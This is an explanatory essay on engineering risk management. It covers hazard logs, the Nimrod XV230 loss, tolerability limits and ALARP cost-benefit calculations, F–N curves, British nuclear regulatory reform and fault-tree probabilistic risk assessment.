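The company considers replacing the chlorine with hypochlorite, which would remove the hazard, but decides against it and records why. It chooses the extra sensor instead, which the assessors expect to fail one time in a hundred when needed. The sensor would lower the probability to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the Remote category, and would reduce the risk to Serious. Spread over 40 years, that probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, half the company's limit.

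Until the sensor is in place and working, this is only a target. The Department of Defense requires programmes to verify that a measure is in place and validate that it is effective. At the works, an engineer would check that the sensor is fitted to the right tank, then simulate a high level and see whether the valve shuts in time. The status field records this progress. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a companion page to the procedure, gives example statuses such as newly opened or awaiting confirmation of safety measures, and recommends that a hazard stay open until somebody has confirmed all its safety measures.

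A sample entry in *Hazard Log*, a glossary page from an Australian consultancy, shows how easily an entry can be closed too soon. The hazard is damage to the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from falling foam, rated probable and catastrophic. The measure is to inspect the tiles in orbit, and the verification is a check that the mission plan includes this inspection. The entry then gives the residual risk as "None" and the status as "closed", although the check covered only the plan and not the spacecraft. Foam could still hit the tiles, and finding a hole does not repair it. The entry also lists an investigation into how to stop the foam falling, but gives no result.

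At the water works, the director responsible signs for the residual risk and the administrator closes the entry. Two years later a driver overfills the tank and the new sensor does not react, though nobody is hurt. An engineer finds that a deposit of ferric chloride, which forms when chlorine corrodes steel, has jammed the floats of both the gauge and the sensor. The sensor therefore tends to fail when the gauge does, and the one-in-a-hundred figure no longer holds. Without that factor, the probability returns to 2 × 10⁻³ and the risk to High. The administrator reopens the entry, because the director signed only for a Serious risk.

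The Ministry of Defence expects an entry to be updated after an incident, and also when a design, a procedure or the operating environment changes, or when new information arrives. For example, if the company hired tankers that pumped faster, the valve might close too late even with a clean sensor.

### Who may sign

The Department of Defense requires the appropriate authority to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, and to accept it again if later evidence shows that the risk is higher or lower than first assessed. The standard leaves the choice of authority to separate instructions. Under the department's 2020 instruction on defence engineering, a programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks, the executive who oversees a group of programmes may accept Serious risks, and the senior acquisition executive of the military service or agency may accept High risks.

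Higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials, partly because a programme manager has a budget and a delivery date to meet, and refusing a risk may endanger both. A more senior official can find more money, delay the programme or cancel it. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the users, who are exposed to it, must also formally agree. This representative must be at the same level as the person signing.

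Who must sign depends on the hazard's score, and the military matrix can rate an immense accident below a small one. A programme manager could therefore accept a one-in-two-million chance of killing a million people without the users' formal agreement, but would need a superior's signature for a two-in-a-million chance of killing one. A busy manager may also be tempted to score a hazard one level lower, since that reduces both scrutiny and work.

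### Hazard logs for hospital software

In England, two National Health Service (NHS) standards also require hazard logs for software. DCB0129 covers the companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The current versions date from 2018 and were still in force in 2025 while NHS England reviewed them.

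The manufacturer and the hospital keep separate logs because a hospital can introduce hazards that the manufacturer never saw. For example, a prescribing system might leave one patient's record on the screen while the next one loads, so that a doctor prescribes for the wrong person. The manufacturer might log this hazard and blank the screen during loading. On a ward with a poor wireless connection, the screen might then stay blank for so long that staff write prescriptions from memory, which is a hazard that belongs in the hospital's log.

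Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee this work. The officer is a clinician because a programmer, for example, may not know which wrong doses are dangerous.

Software also makes the likelihood score harder to defend. The Department of Defense holds that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It therefore classifies software by how severe the possible accident is and how much control the software has over the equipment. The NHS standards do call for a likelihood score, which for a new system has to come largely from the judgement of the people assessing it.

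### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct.

The aircraft had a recent safety case, an argument that it was safe, based on a log of its hazards. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

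BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the Nimrod hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both.

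The log therefore contained the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully before signing them off, and QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader told the inquest that the explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

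People had assumed throughout that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. ISO/IEC warn against inferring a low risk from an absence of accidents in this way. The Nimrod's record also wasn't clean, because a hot air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, while the safety case was still under way. The review calls this a missed "wake up call", and such an incident should make engineers revisit an entry in the hazard log.

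In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed. He complained that safety cases often gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He also passed on a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about arguments that claim all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cite the hazard log as proof. The log may still list some of those hazards as open.

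The government accepted 80 of the Haddon-Cave review's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), and set up that authority as a new regulator in April 2010. The government rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which he had hoped would stop people from assuming safety from the start. The habit has persisted, and according to the authority's own *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, safety cases have all too often been stores of evidence with no coherent thread connecting the evidence to the claim of safety.

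### What the rows leave out

More careful reading of the log could have saved XV230, because H73 was already in it, but it wouldn't help with a hazard that nobody has entered. Under ASEMS, a team should list accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that have happened, but what it can conceive of depends on its members and what they have seen. Even if the team thinks of an unprecedented accident, it can close the entry in good faith as "not considered credible" and may never receive any evidence that it was wrong.

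Large logs need further sorting. *Geological Disposal GOSA Volume 1 Construction and Non Radiological Safety Assessment*, from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, describes a hazard log for an underground store for radioactive waste. The assessors screened the log for the most likely hazards with the greatest potential for harm, and grouped the non-radiological ones into twelve fault sequences. This makes a long log manageable, but a screen that favours likely hazards can also drop an unlikely one that is far more destructive.

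The other weakness is that assessors usually score one row at a time. The Nimrod's danger had built up over two decades. Its makers fitted the original hot air duct in about 1969, added a second duct for an air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Hot pipes need not start a fire if fuel never reaches them, and a fuel leak in a cold compartment may do little harm, so an engineer who reviewed either hazard alone could reasonably have found it tolerable.

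Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, because a log of 100 hazards has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. The Ministry of Defence requires its log reports to show links between hazards and accidents, and these links help assessors find the combinations that matter. At the water works, such a link would lead from the jammed floats to the relief valve, since the same deposit could block the valve too. If it did, the estimate of 2 × 10⁻³ would be too low. But somebody has to suspect the connection before they can enter it in the log. The Hazards Forum's *Cascading and Interconnected Hazards Workshop* (2025) reports that participants felt they had a very limited understanding of good practice in novel and uncertain conditions.

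### Searching for missing hazards

Engineers look for missing hazards with structured searches. The best known is the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team that includes designers and operators divides the plant into short sections and states what each section is meant to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to describe possible deviations, such as "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

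On the pipe that carries chlorine from the tank to the water, "more pressure" could cause a burst, which is a familiar hazard. "Reverse flow" is less obvious. It would draw water back up the pipe to mix with the chlorine, and wet chlorine corrodes steel quickly, so the water supply could weaken the tank. The guide words make people consider cases they might have skipped. However, teams usually consider one deviation at a time, so HAZOP is better at finding single causes than causes that occur together.

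Independent reviewers can notice what the first team assumed, provided they study the system itself. QinetiQ was the independent reviewer for the Nimrod and did not read the reports. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to check the process and neglect the substance. He noted that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

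Incident reports can reveal hazards for the log that neither the team nor its reviewers imagined. They work best for failures that happen often in mild forms. The water company learned about the jammed floats from an overfilling that hurt nobody, but some disasters may happen without any such warning.

*Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods* (Potts and colleagues, 2014) provides some direct evidence of how much structured searches miss. It reports on two workshops, held on the same day, about a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. One workshop used a structured "what if" method and found 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and found 72. Each method found fewer than half of the risks the other found. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with the risks that earlier investigations and staff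 interviews at the clinic had identified.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both workshops missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If the workshops had 30 risks in common, which is about the most the result allows, they found 61 + 72 − 30 = 103 different risks between them. If they had also searched independently, and every risk was equally easy to find, the total would be about

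61 × 72 ÷ 30 ≈ 146,

so both would have missed some 43 risks, or about 30 per cent. A smaller overlap would mean a larger share. This is one clinic, and many of the missing risks may have been trivial. But risks are not equally easy to find, and an accident that needs several unusual failures at once is probably among the hardest, so the missing share of such accidents could well be higher than 30 per cent.

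## Setting the level of risk that is accepted

The director at the water treatment works can sign off a residual risk only if someone has decided what level of risk is low enough. The company's limit of one death in a million per year is invented, but regulators use real limits and give reasons for them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account of how the British regulator makes decisions, sorts these reasons into three kinds.

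An *equity-based* criterion rests on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it sets a maximum risk for any one person. A *utility-based* criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. A *technology-based* criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

HSE combines three ways of setting the accepted level of risk because it finds fault with each on its own. Limits on individual risk tend to rest on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best technology would oblige furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a pharmaceutical factory.

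### Limits for one person

The combined scheme, called the tolerability of risk framework, has two boundaries for the risk of death.

| Person exposed | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |

The tolerable region lies between the boundaries. People put up with risks in this region for the sake of jobs, electricity or clean water, provided the operator has assessed the risks properly and keeps them *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

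HSE justifies the lower boundary on the grounds that an extra risk of one in a million a year is tiny compared with the risk of dying from any cause, which it puts at about one in a hundred per year averaged over a lifetime. The upper limits are much looser because HSE took them from the activities that are hardest to control, and it admits that they "rarely bite". For example, in 1999–2000 one in 21,438 construction workers died at work, as did one in 12,984 workers in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing).

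The water company has set its upper limit at HSE's lower boundary, which is strict. HSE would class the worker's risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷ as broadly acceptable, and even the 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ that follows from Smith and Warwick's rate is more than a hundred times below its limit for workers. At 8.4 × 10⁻⁶, HSE would expect the company to look for further precautions but not to close the works.

These limits apply to a person's total risk from all hazards at the site. A worker who faces twenty hazards, each with a risk just under one in a million, has a total risk of nearly twenty in a million. Each hazard should therefore get only a share of the limit. Comparing each hazard separately with the whole limit is the same mistake as splitting a hazard to improve its score in a matrix.

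The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British reactors, expresses the two boundaries as pairs of numbers in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The upper number in each pair is the Basic Safety Level, which a new plant should at least meet. The lower is the Basic Safety Objective, below which inspectors should not spend more time on the matter. For accidents, the Basic Safety Level is a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per year for any individual, on or off the site, and the Basic Safety Objective is 1 in a million per year.

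Other targets are radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv) per year. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a taskforce that the prime minister had appointed, explains where the lowest of them comes from. Radiation protection assumes that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of fatal cancer in proportion, at 5 per cent per sievert. The dose that corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk is therefore

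10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 2 × 10⁻⁵ sieverts = 0.02 mSv per year.

ONR uses this figure as its objective for anybody living near a plant in normal operation. The legal limit is 1 mSv.

### One ALARP calculation

"Reasonably practicable" is a phrase from British law. Under a judgment that HSE quotes, the owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are in gross disproportion to the risk it averts. The precaution is therefore still compulsory if they only slightly outweigh the risk.

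A company that wants to show gross disproportion needs a monetary value for preventing a death. HSE uses the *value of preventing a fatality*, which it takes from the appraisal of road schemes. This value roughly reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay about £13 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay about £1.3 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The value does not measure the worth of a particular person or the compensation a court would award.

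HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an imaginary chemical plant with 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200, and its frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year. In 2003 prices a prevented death counts for £1,336,800, so the deaths contribute

20 × £1,336,800 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 = £6,684.

Adding the injuries, which are given lower values, brings the total benefit of eliminating the risk of explosion to £9,283. HSE then multiplies this by a *disproportion factor*, which rises with the size of the risk, and considers a factor above 10 unlikely here. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000.

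The result is only as reliable as the frequency estimate, and HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely, the ceiling would be about £280,000, so a company that used this calculation to reject a £200,000 measure would not have made a compelling case. HSE also forbids companies to use such calculations to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective.

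Multiplying frequency by deaths is also a problem for rare disasters, because it gives them no more weight than smaller, more frequent accidents with the same expected deaths. Suppose a different accident at the plant would kill 2,000 people but had a frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. Its deaths would also contribute £6,684, so by this arithmetic the company need spend no more to prevent it than to prevent an accident that would kill a work crew. HSE allows for a higher disproportion factor when the consequences are greater, but this leaves open how much higher it should be.

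### Limits on large accidents

A limit on the risk to any one person does not restrict how many people a single accident can kill. A plant can meet the limit whether it exposes ten neighbours or ten thousand to a given risk. Regulators address this with an *F–N curve*, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic.

Each point on the curve gives the frequency of accidents that kill a given number of people or more. Suppose that a burst of the first chlorine tank would kill five people and a double burst would kill twenty (invented numbers). With the frequencies estimated earlier, the curve starts at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year for one death and stays there up to five, because every burst kills at least that many. It then drops to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the frequency of the double burst, and stays there up to twenty deaths, where it ends. A criterion is a line on the same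 graph, and the site passes if its whole curve is below that line.

HSE sets one point on the British line. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the Canvey Island studies, which Parliament discussed. Ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable, and HSE turned their decision into a general limit. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of risk, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

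Analysts usually extend the line from that point so that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. In the 1980s, the Netherlands adopted a steeper line, on which such an accident must be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
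| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. The chlorine tanks pass both, but the double burst is 2,000 times below the British line and only ten times below the Dutch one. The Dutch line has served as a guide, which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons, while the limit for an individual, one in a million per year, was binding. A Dutch planning law in force since 2024 relies more on mapped zones around hazardous sites, where people need protection from fire, explosion or poisonous gas.

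British nuclear sites have a stricter limit than chemical works. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, ONR sets a level of 1 in 100,000 per year for the whole site and an objective of 1 in 10 million. The level is ten times stricter than the extended HSE line, and the objective matches the Dutch line.

None of these lines limits the number of sites. Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in the 2000s. If all of them had been at HSE's limit, an accident with 50 or more deaths would have happened about every three and a half years on average. Most sites were well below the limit, but about 50 were above it.

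### Whether a large accident should count for more

The British line, in its extended form, gives equal weight to deaths in large and small accidents. The Dutch line gives more weight to the large ones, for two reasons. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and leave a town without the people who would have rebuilt it, so the thousandth death may do more damage than the first. The public also reacts more strongly to one crash with a hundred victims than to a hundred crashes with one victim each.

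Spending a safety budget according to the Dutch line, however, would save fewer lives in total if deaths in small accidents were cheaper to prevent. People killed in small accidents lose just as much as the victims of a disaster. It is also doubtful that the public wants large accidents to be given extra weight. For *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) surveyed people about the London Underground. Respondents would pay about 50% more for safety there than on the roads, but there was no clear sign that they would pay extra to prevent deaths in large accidents.

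Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, doubted that any formula based on the number of deaths could capture the public reaction. They argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come next. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody immediately, yet it changed the prospects of the nuclear industry. A train crash with many victims may change little, because people think they understand trains. On this view, a steep line is a poor substitute for asking what an accident would reveal about the technology. The objection doesn't apply to the argument about overwhelmed hospitals, which concerns physical damage rather than opinion and grows stronger as accidents get larger.

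F–N lines also have a technical fault, which Evans and Verlander described in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). A site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however far below the line the rest of the curve is. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill 1,000 people, with a frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year. The plant fails the British line, although the expected number of deaths is only 0.02 per year. A second plant whose curve runs just below the line from one death to 1,000 passes, although the expected number is nearly 0.075 per year. Evans and Verlander preferred to add up the expected harm, with extra weight for large accidents if society wants it. That would be more consistent, but somebody would still have to choose the weight.

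### Targets for aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators start from the accident record and divide it among an aircraft's systems. The guidance behind the American and European rules gives the reasoning. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause one serious accident per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could be catastrophic, which gives each of them a share of

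10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Because of how Boeing rated MCAS, this limit did not apply to it. The European guidance calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary. An aircraft with three hundred such possible failures could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the overall target by a factor of three. A later section discusses whether anybody can demonstrate a probability as small as 10⁻⁹.

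A limit of one in a billion per flight hour is also less reassuring than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 75 million hours. If each of the hundred possible catastrophic failures were at its limit, seven or eight catastrophic accidents would be expected over that time. Regulators have also set different targets for different aircraft. American guidance has allowed a probability of up to one in a million per hour for catastrophic failures in small single-engined aeroplanes, which have always had a higher accident rate. The targets therefore reflect the level of safety each branch of aviation had already achieved, more than any general view of the value of preventing a death.

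In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to an individual's life and health. It quantified this with two goals. For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans had an annual risk of about 5 in 10,000 for accidental death and about 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer, so the goals came to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

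Engineers can't easily design a valve to meet a cancer rate, so the commission's staff use targets for the reactor itself as substitutes. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000.

Both American health goals are averages for nearby individuals, so they do not limit the total number of deaths. Two identical reactors, one beside a large town and one in open country, could meet them equally well. The goals also count only deaths, so an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011 could satisfy them and still be a national disaster. That accident killed nobody through acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

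### At least as good as what exists

The commission's other general goal was for nuclear power to be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity. French railways use a similar comparison as their main criterion. Under the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system.

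The word "globally" allows a designer to trade one hazard against another. A driverless metro could be accepted with slightly more door accidents than the old line if it had enough fewer collisions to compensate. Nobody has to put a price on a life or agree on an absolute level of acceptable risk, and passengers are unlikely to object to a system that is safer than the one they already use. The standard also rises as better trains replace old ones.

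The principle works badly for very rare accidents, because the old system's record may not contain any. For example, a designer who had to match the large LPG tanks would know only an upper limit on their failure rate, not the rate to match. The principle also cannot be applied to a technology that has no existing equivalent. HSE compares novel hazards with hazards that are similar in some way and demands strict controls, but the assessor must still decide what counts as similar.

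### What people accept, and what they say they accept

All these criteria rest on a belief about how much risk people will accept. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this level from behaviour in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so the risks people already ran revealed their preferences. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on it or earned from it. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electricity generation.

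Behaviour is a doubtful guide to which risks people accept, however, because they may not know about a risk or may not be able to afford to avoid it. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, therefore asked people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how safe each ought to be. They thought many of the existing risks were too high. So a society may live with risks that its members find unacceptable, which weakens Starr's method and any limit based only on past accident rates.

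The participants partly agreed with Starr. They would allow more risk where the benefit was greater or the risk was voluntary. But 76 people from one town cannot represent a country, and they did not have to pay for the safety they asked for. Neither method gives a number that a regulator could simply adopt.

HSE also distinguishes between people who have some choice and people who have little, but its limit for the public is only ten times stricter than the one for workers. A worker at the treatment works receives wages and may be able to find another job. A neighbour gets the same clean water as everybody else in the district, but only the neighbour lives near the chlorine. Cost-benefit analysis ignores this difference because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson took it into account in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003),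 where he argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it forms part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The neighbour could accept the tank if other districts carried comparable burdens from which the neighbour benefits. Hansson's test gives no figure either, and a company would find it hard to apply to a single tank.

Averages can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in Great Britain, a risk below HSE's lower boundary. HSE still enforced the rules firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, endangering their tenants, who were often young.

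### Who sets the number

In Britain, both ministers and regulators have chosen between these views at different times. Ministers made the decision about Canvey. HSE wrote its first document on tolerable nuclear risk in 1988, in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. ONR later based its targets on HSE's figures.

Fingleton argues that elected government should set the accepted level of risk, because the decision depends on how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. In his account, regulators set the level because government had not, and they became too cautious. ONR's objective of 0.02 mSv per year is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 mSv that the average person in the UK receives, mostly from natural sources and medicine. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv. The regulator lowered its dose targets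 in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, not because estimates of the danger had risen. Fingleton says that the targets raise the cost of reactors without any meaningful gain in health.

Stop Sizewell C, a group campaigning against a new power station in Suffolk, disagrees. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) maintains that ONR is already generally proportionate. Another defence is that the objectives are only a guide for inspectors on when to stop asking questions. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat them as real targets. His dose example is persuasive, but it concerns small routine exposures. He accepts that some of the other targets reflect the potential for large accidents, and asks for a review of those without showing that they are too strict.

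The government accepted his main point in March 2026 and, in a statement to the UK Parliament, promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear industry interprets the tolerability framework. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, adds that the panel was to report by June and that the government would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that, by the end of September, a think tank had found the promised clarification of risk definitions more than 90 days late. Meanwhile, ONR consulted the public on a revision of its safety principles. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). The regulator could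 therefore finish its revision before the government has settled the level of risk on which the principles are based.

An elected government has a better claim than a regulator to decide what risks the public should bear, but this government has committed itself to building reactors, so it has an interest in a looser limit. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a legal commentary, considers how far the reforms may weaken regulatory independence. The US military can refer a programme manager's serious risks to a more senior official. A government has no comparable superior, so the safeguard would have to be public debate before the limit is set.

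### The case against fixed limits

Some critics object to any fixed numerical limit. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that people accept options rather than risks in themselves, and that each option combines a risk with benefits and other drawbacks. A patient may sensibly choose an operation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of death if the disease is worse, and refuse a one-in-a-million risk that brings no benefit. A limit that ignores the alternatives can therefore rule out a good option or allow a risk that has no benefit.

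HSE's practice gives the critics some support. It advises against most new housing where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million per year, but treats the risk to people already living near a plant as unacceptable only above 100 in a million per year. The difference is deliberate, because refusing permission for new houses costs less than altering a working plant.

Fixed numerical limits can also produce odd results in cases close to the limit. Britain applies a pass-or-fail test to the population around a proposed reactor. *Too Close To Home* (2026), an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes how the test divides the surroundings into twelve slices and gives more weight to people near the site. No slice may exceed the equivalent of 5,000 people per square kilometre, so one extra housing estate could decide whether a site passes. Fingleton wants the test revised because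 it does not reflect the safety of modern reactors.

Defenders of a limit reply that it is only part of the scheme. Below it, ALARP still requires the operator to remove pointless dangers, and HSE permits exceptions above it, for instance when emergency crews are saving lives. The limit protects the few people who would otherwise bear a large risk because many others gain a little. Stephenson Harwood concede that it also lets developers know what is required of them. A limit fixed in advance is also harder to manipulate than a cost-benefit analysis, which the operator usually prepares using its own estimates.

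The population test has another advantage when an accident is very rare, because it limits how many people could be hurt and doesn't depend on a probability that nobody can check. HSE goes further in principle, and holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. It doesn't specify how large a consequence would have to be, and the only figure it gives for a large accident is the one from Canvey Island, for 50 deaths.

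## Calculating the probability of an accident that has not happened

A limit such as HSE's, 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident with 50 or more deaths, is useful only if engineers can estimate the accident's frequency. When the accident has never happened, they calculate its frequency from smaller failures that have. Pumps, valves and circuit breakers fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and a severe accident usually needs several of them to fail together. In *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), engineers list the combinations of failures that would cause the accident, calculate the probability of each, and add the probabilities.

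Nuclear engineers developed much of the method, so a reactor is a natural example. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay, and pumps have to carry that heat away. The pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, two diesel generators start, and either can run the pumps alone. If neither works, the core will overheat and melt unless engineers restore power in time. The probabilities in this example are invented.

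### From a power cut to a melted core

The calculation begins with an *initiating event*, a disturbance the plant has to respond to, such as a loss of grid power, a burst pipe or a fire. Suppose this reactor loses grid power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times per year.

An *event tree* traces what could happen next. It splits into two branches at each safeguard, one for success and one for failure, and every path through the tree ends in a safe state or an accident. Here the tree splits at the emergency power supply and again at the engineers' attempt to restore the grid, which fails one time in five. Only one path leads to a damaged core, and its frequency is

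0.05 × P(no emergency power) × 0.2 per year.

A full study has a tree for every initiating event and adds the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

The missing probability comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a generator fails because its engine does not start (5 times in 10,000 demands), the breaker connecting it to the pumps stays open (3 times) or it has no cooling water (2 times). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes a real case of a stuck breaker. When the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost grid power in 1996, both generators started but one breaker did not close, and operators needed almost two and a half hours to close it.

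Any one of the three causes is enough, so they meet at an OR gate. The generator works only if all three causes are absent, so

P(generator fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)(1 − 0.0003)(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.001.

For small probabilities, simple addition gives nearly the same answer. The emergency supply fails only if both generators fail, so an AND gate joins the two failures. The analyst multiplies one generator's failure probability by the probability that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. If the failures are independent, the second probability is also 0.001, and the product is one in a million. The core damage frequency is then 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million per year.

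Analysts must also check whether the same failure appears in more than one place. If both generators drew fuel from one tank, "tank empty" would appear under both of their OR gates, and multiplying the two totals would treat the tank as if it had to run dry twice. Analysts therefore reduce the tree to its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the top event. The empty tank is a cut set by itself. If the tank ran dry only once in 100,000 demands, it would still contribute ten times as much as all the double failures combined.

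### When safeguards fail together

The shared tank is on the drawings, so an analyst can put it in the tree. Many shared causes are on no drawing, such as a bad batch of fuel or a mistake in the maintenance manual for both engines. The *beta-factor model* covers these *common-cause failures* with a single number, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also disable its twin. If each generator fails with probability q = 0.001, and a tenth of those failures share a cause, then

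P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1 in 10,000.

The emergency supply is a hundred times less reliable than it seemed, and the core damage frequency rises from one in 100 million to one in a million per year. Shared causes contribute more than 99 per cent of this frequency. A third identical generator would hardly change the result, because in this model a shared cause disables all three. Replacing one generator with a different make in another building would help more, since that should reduce β.

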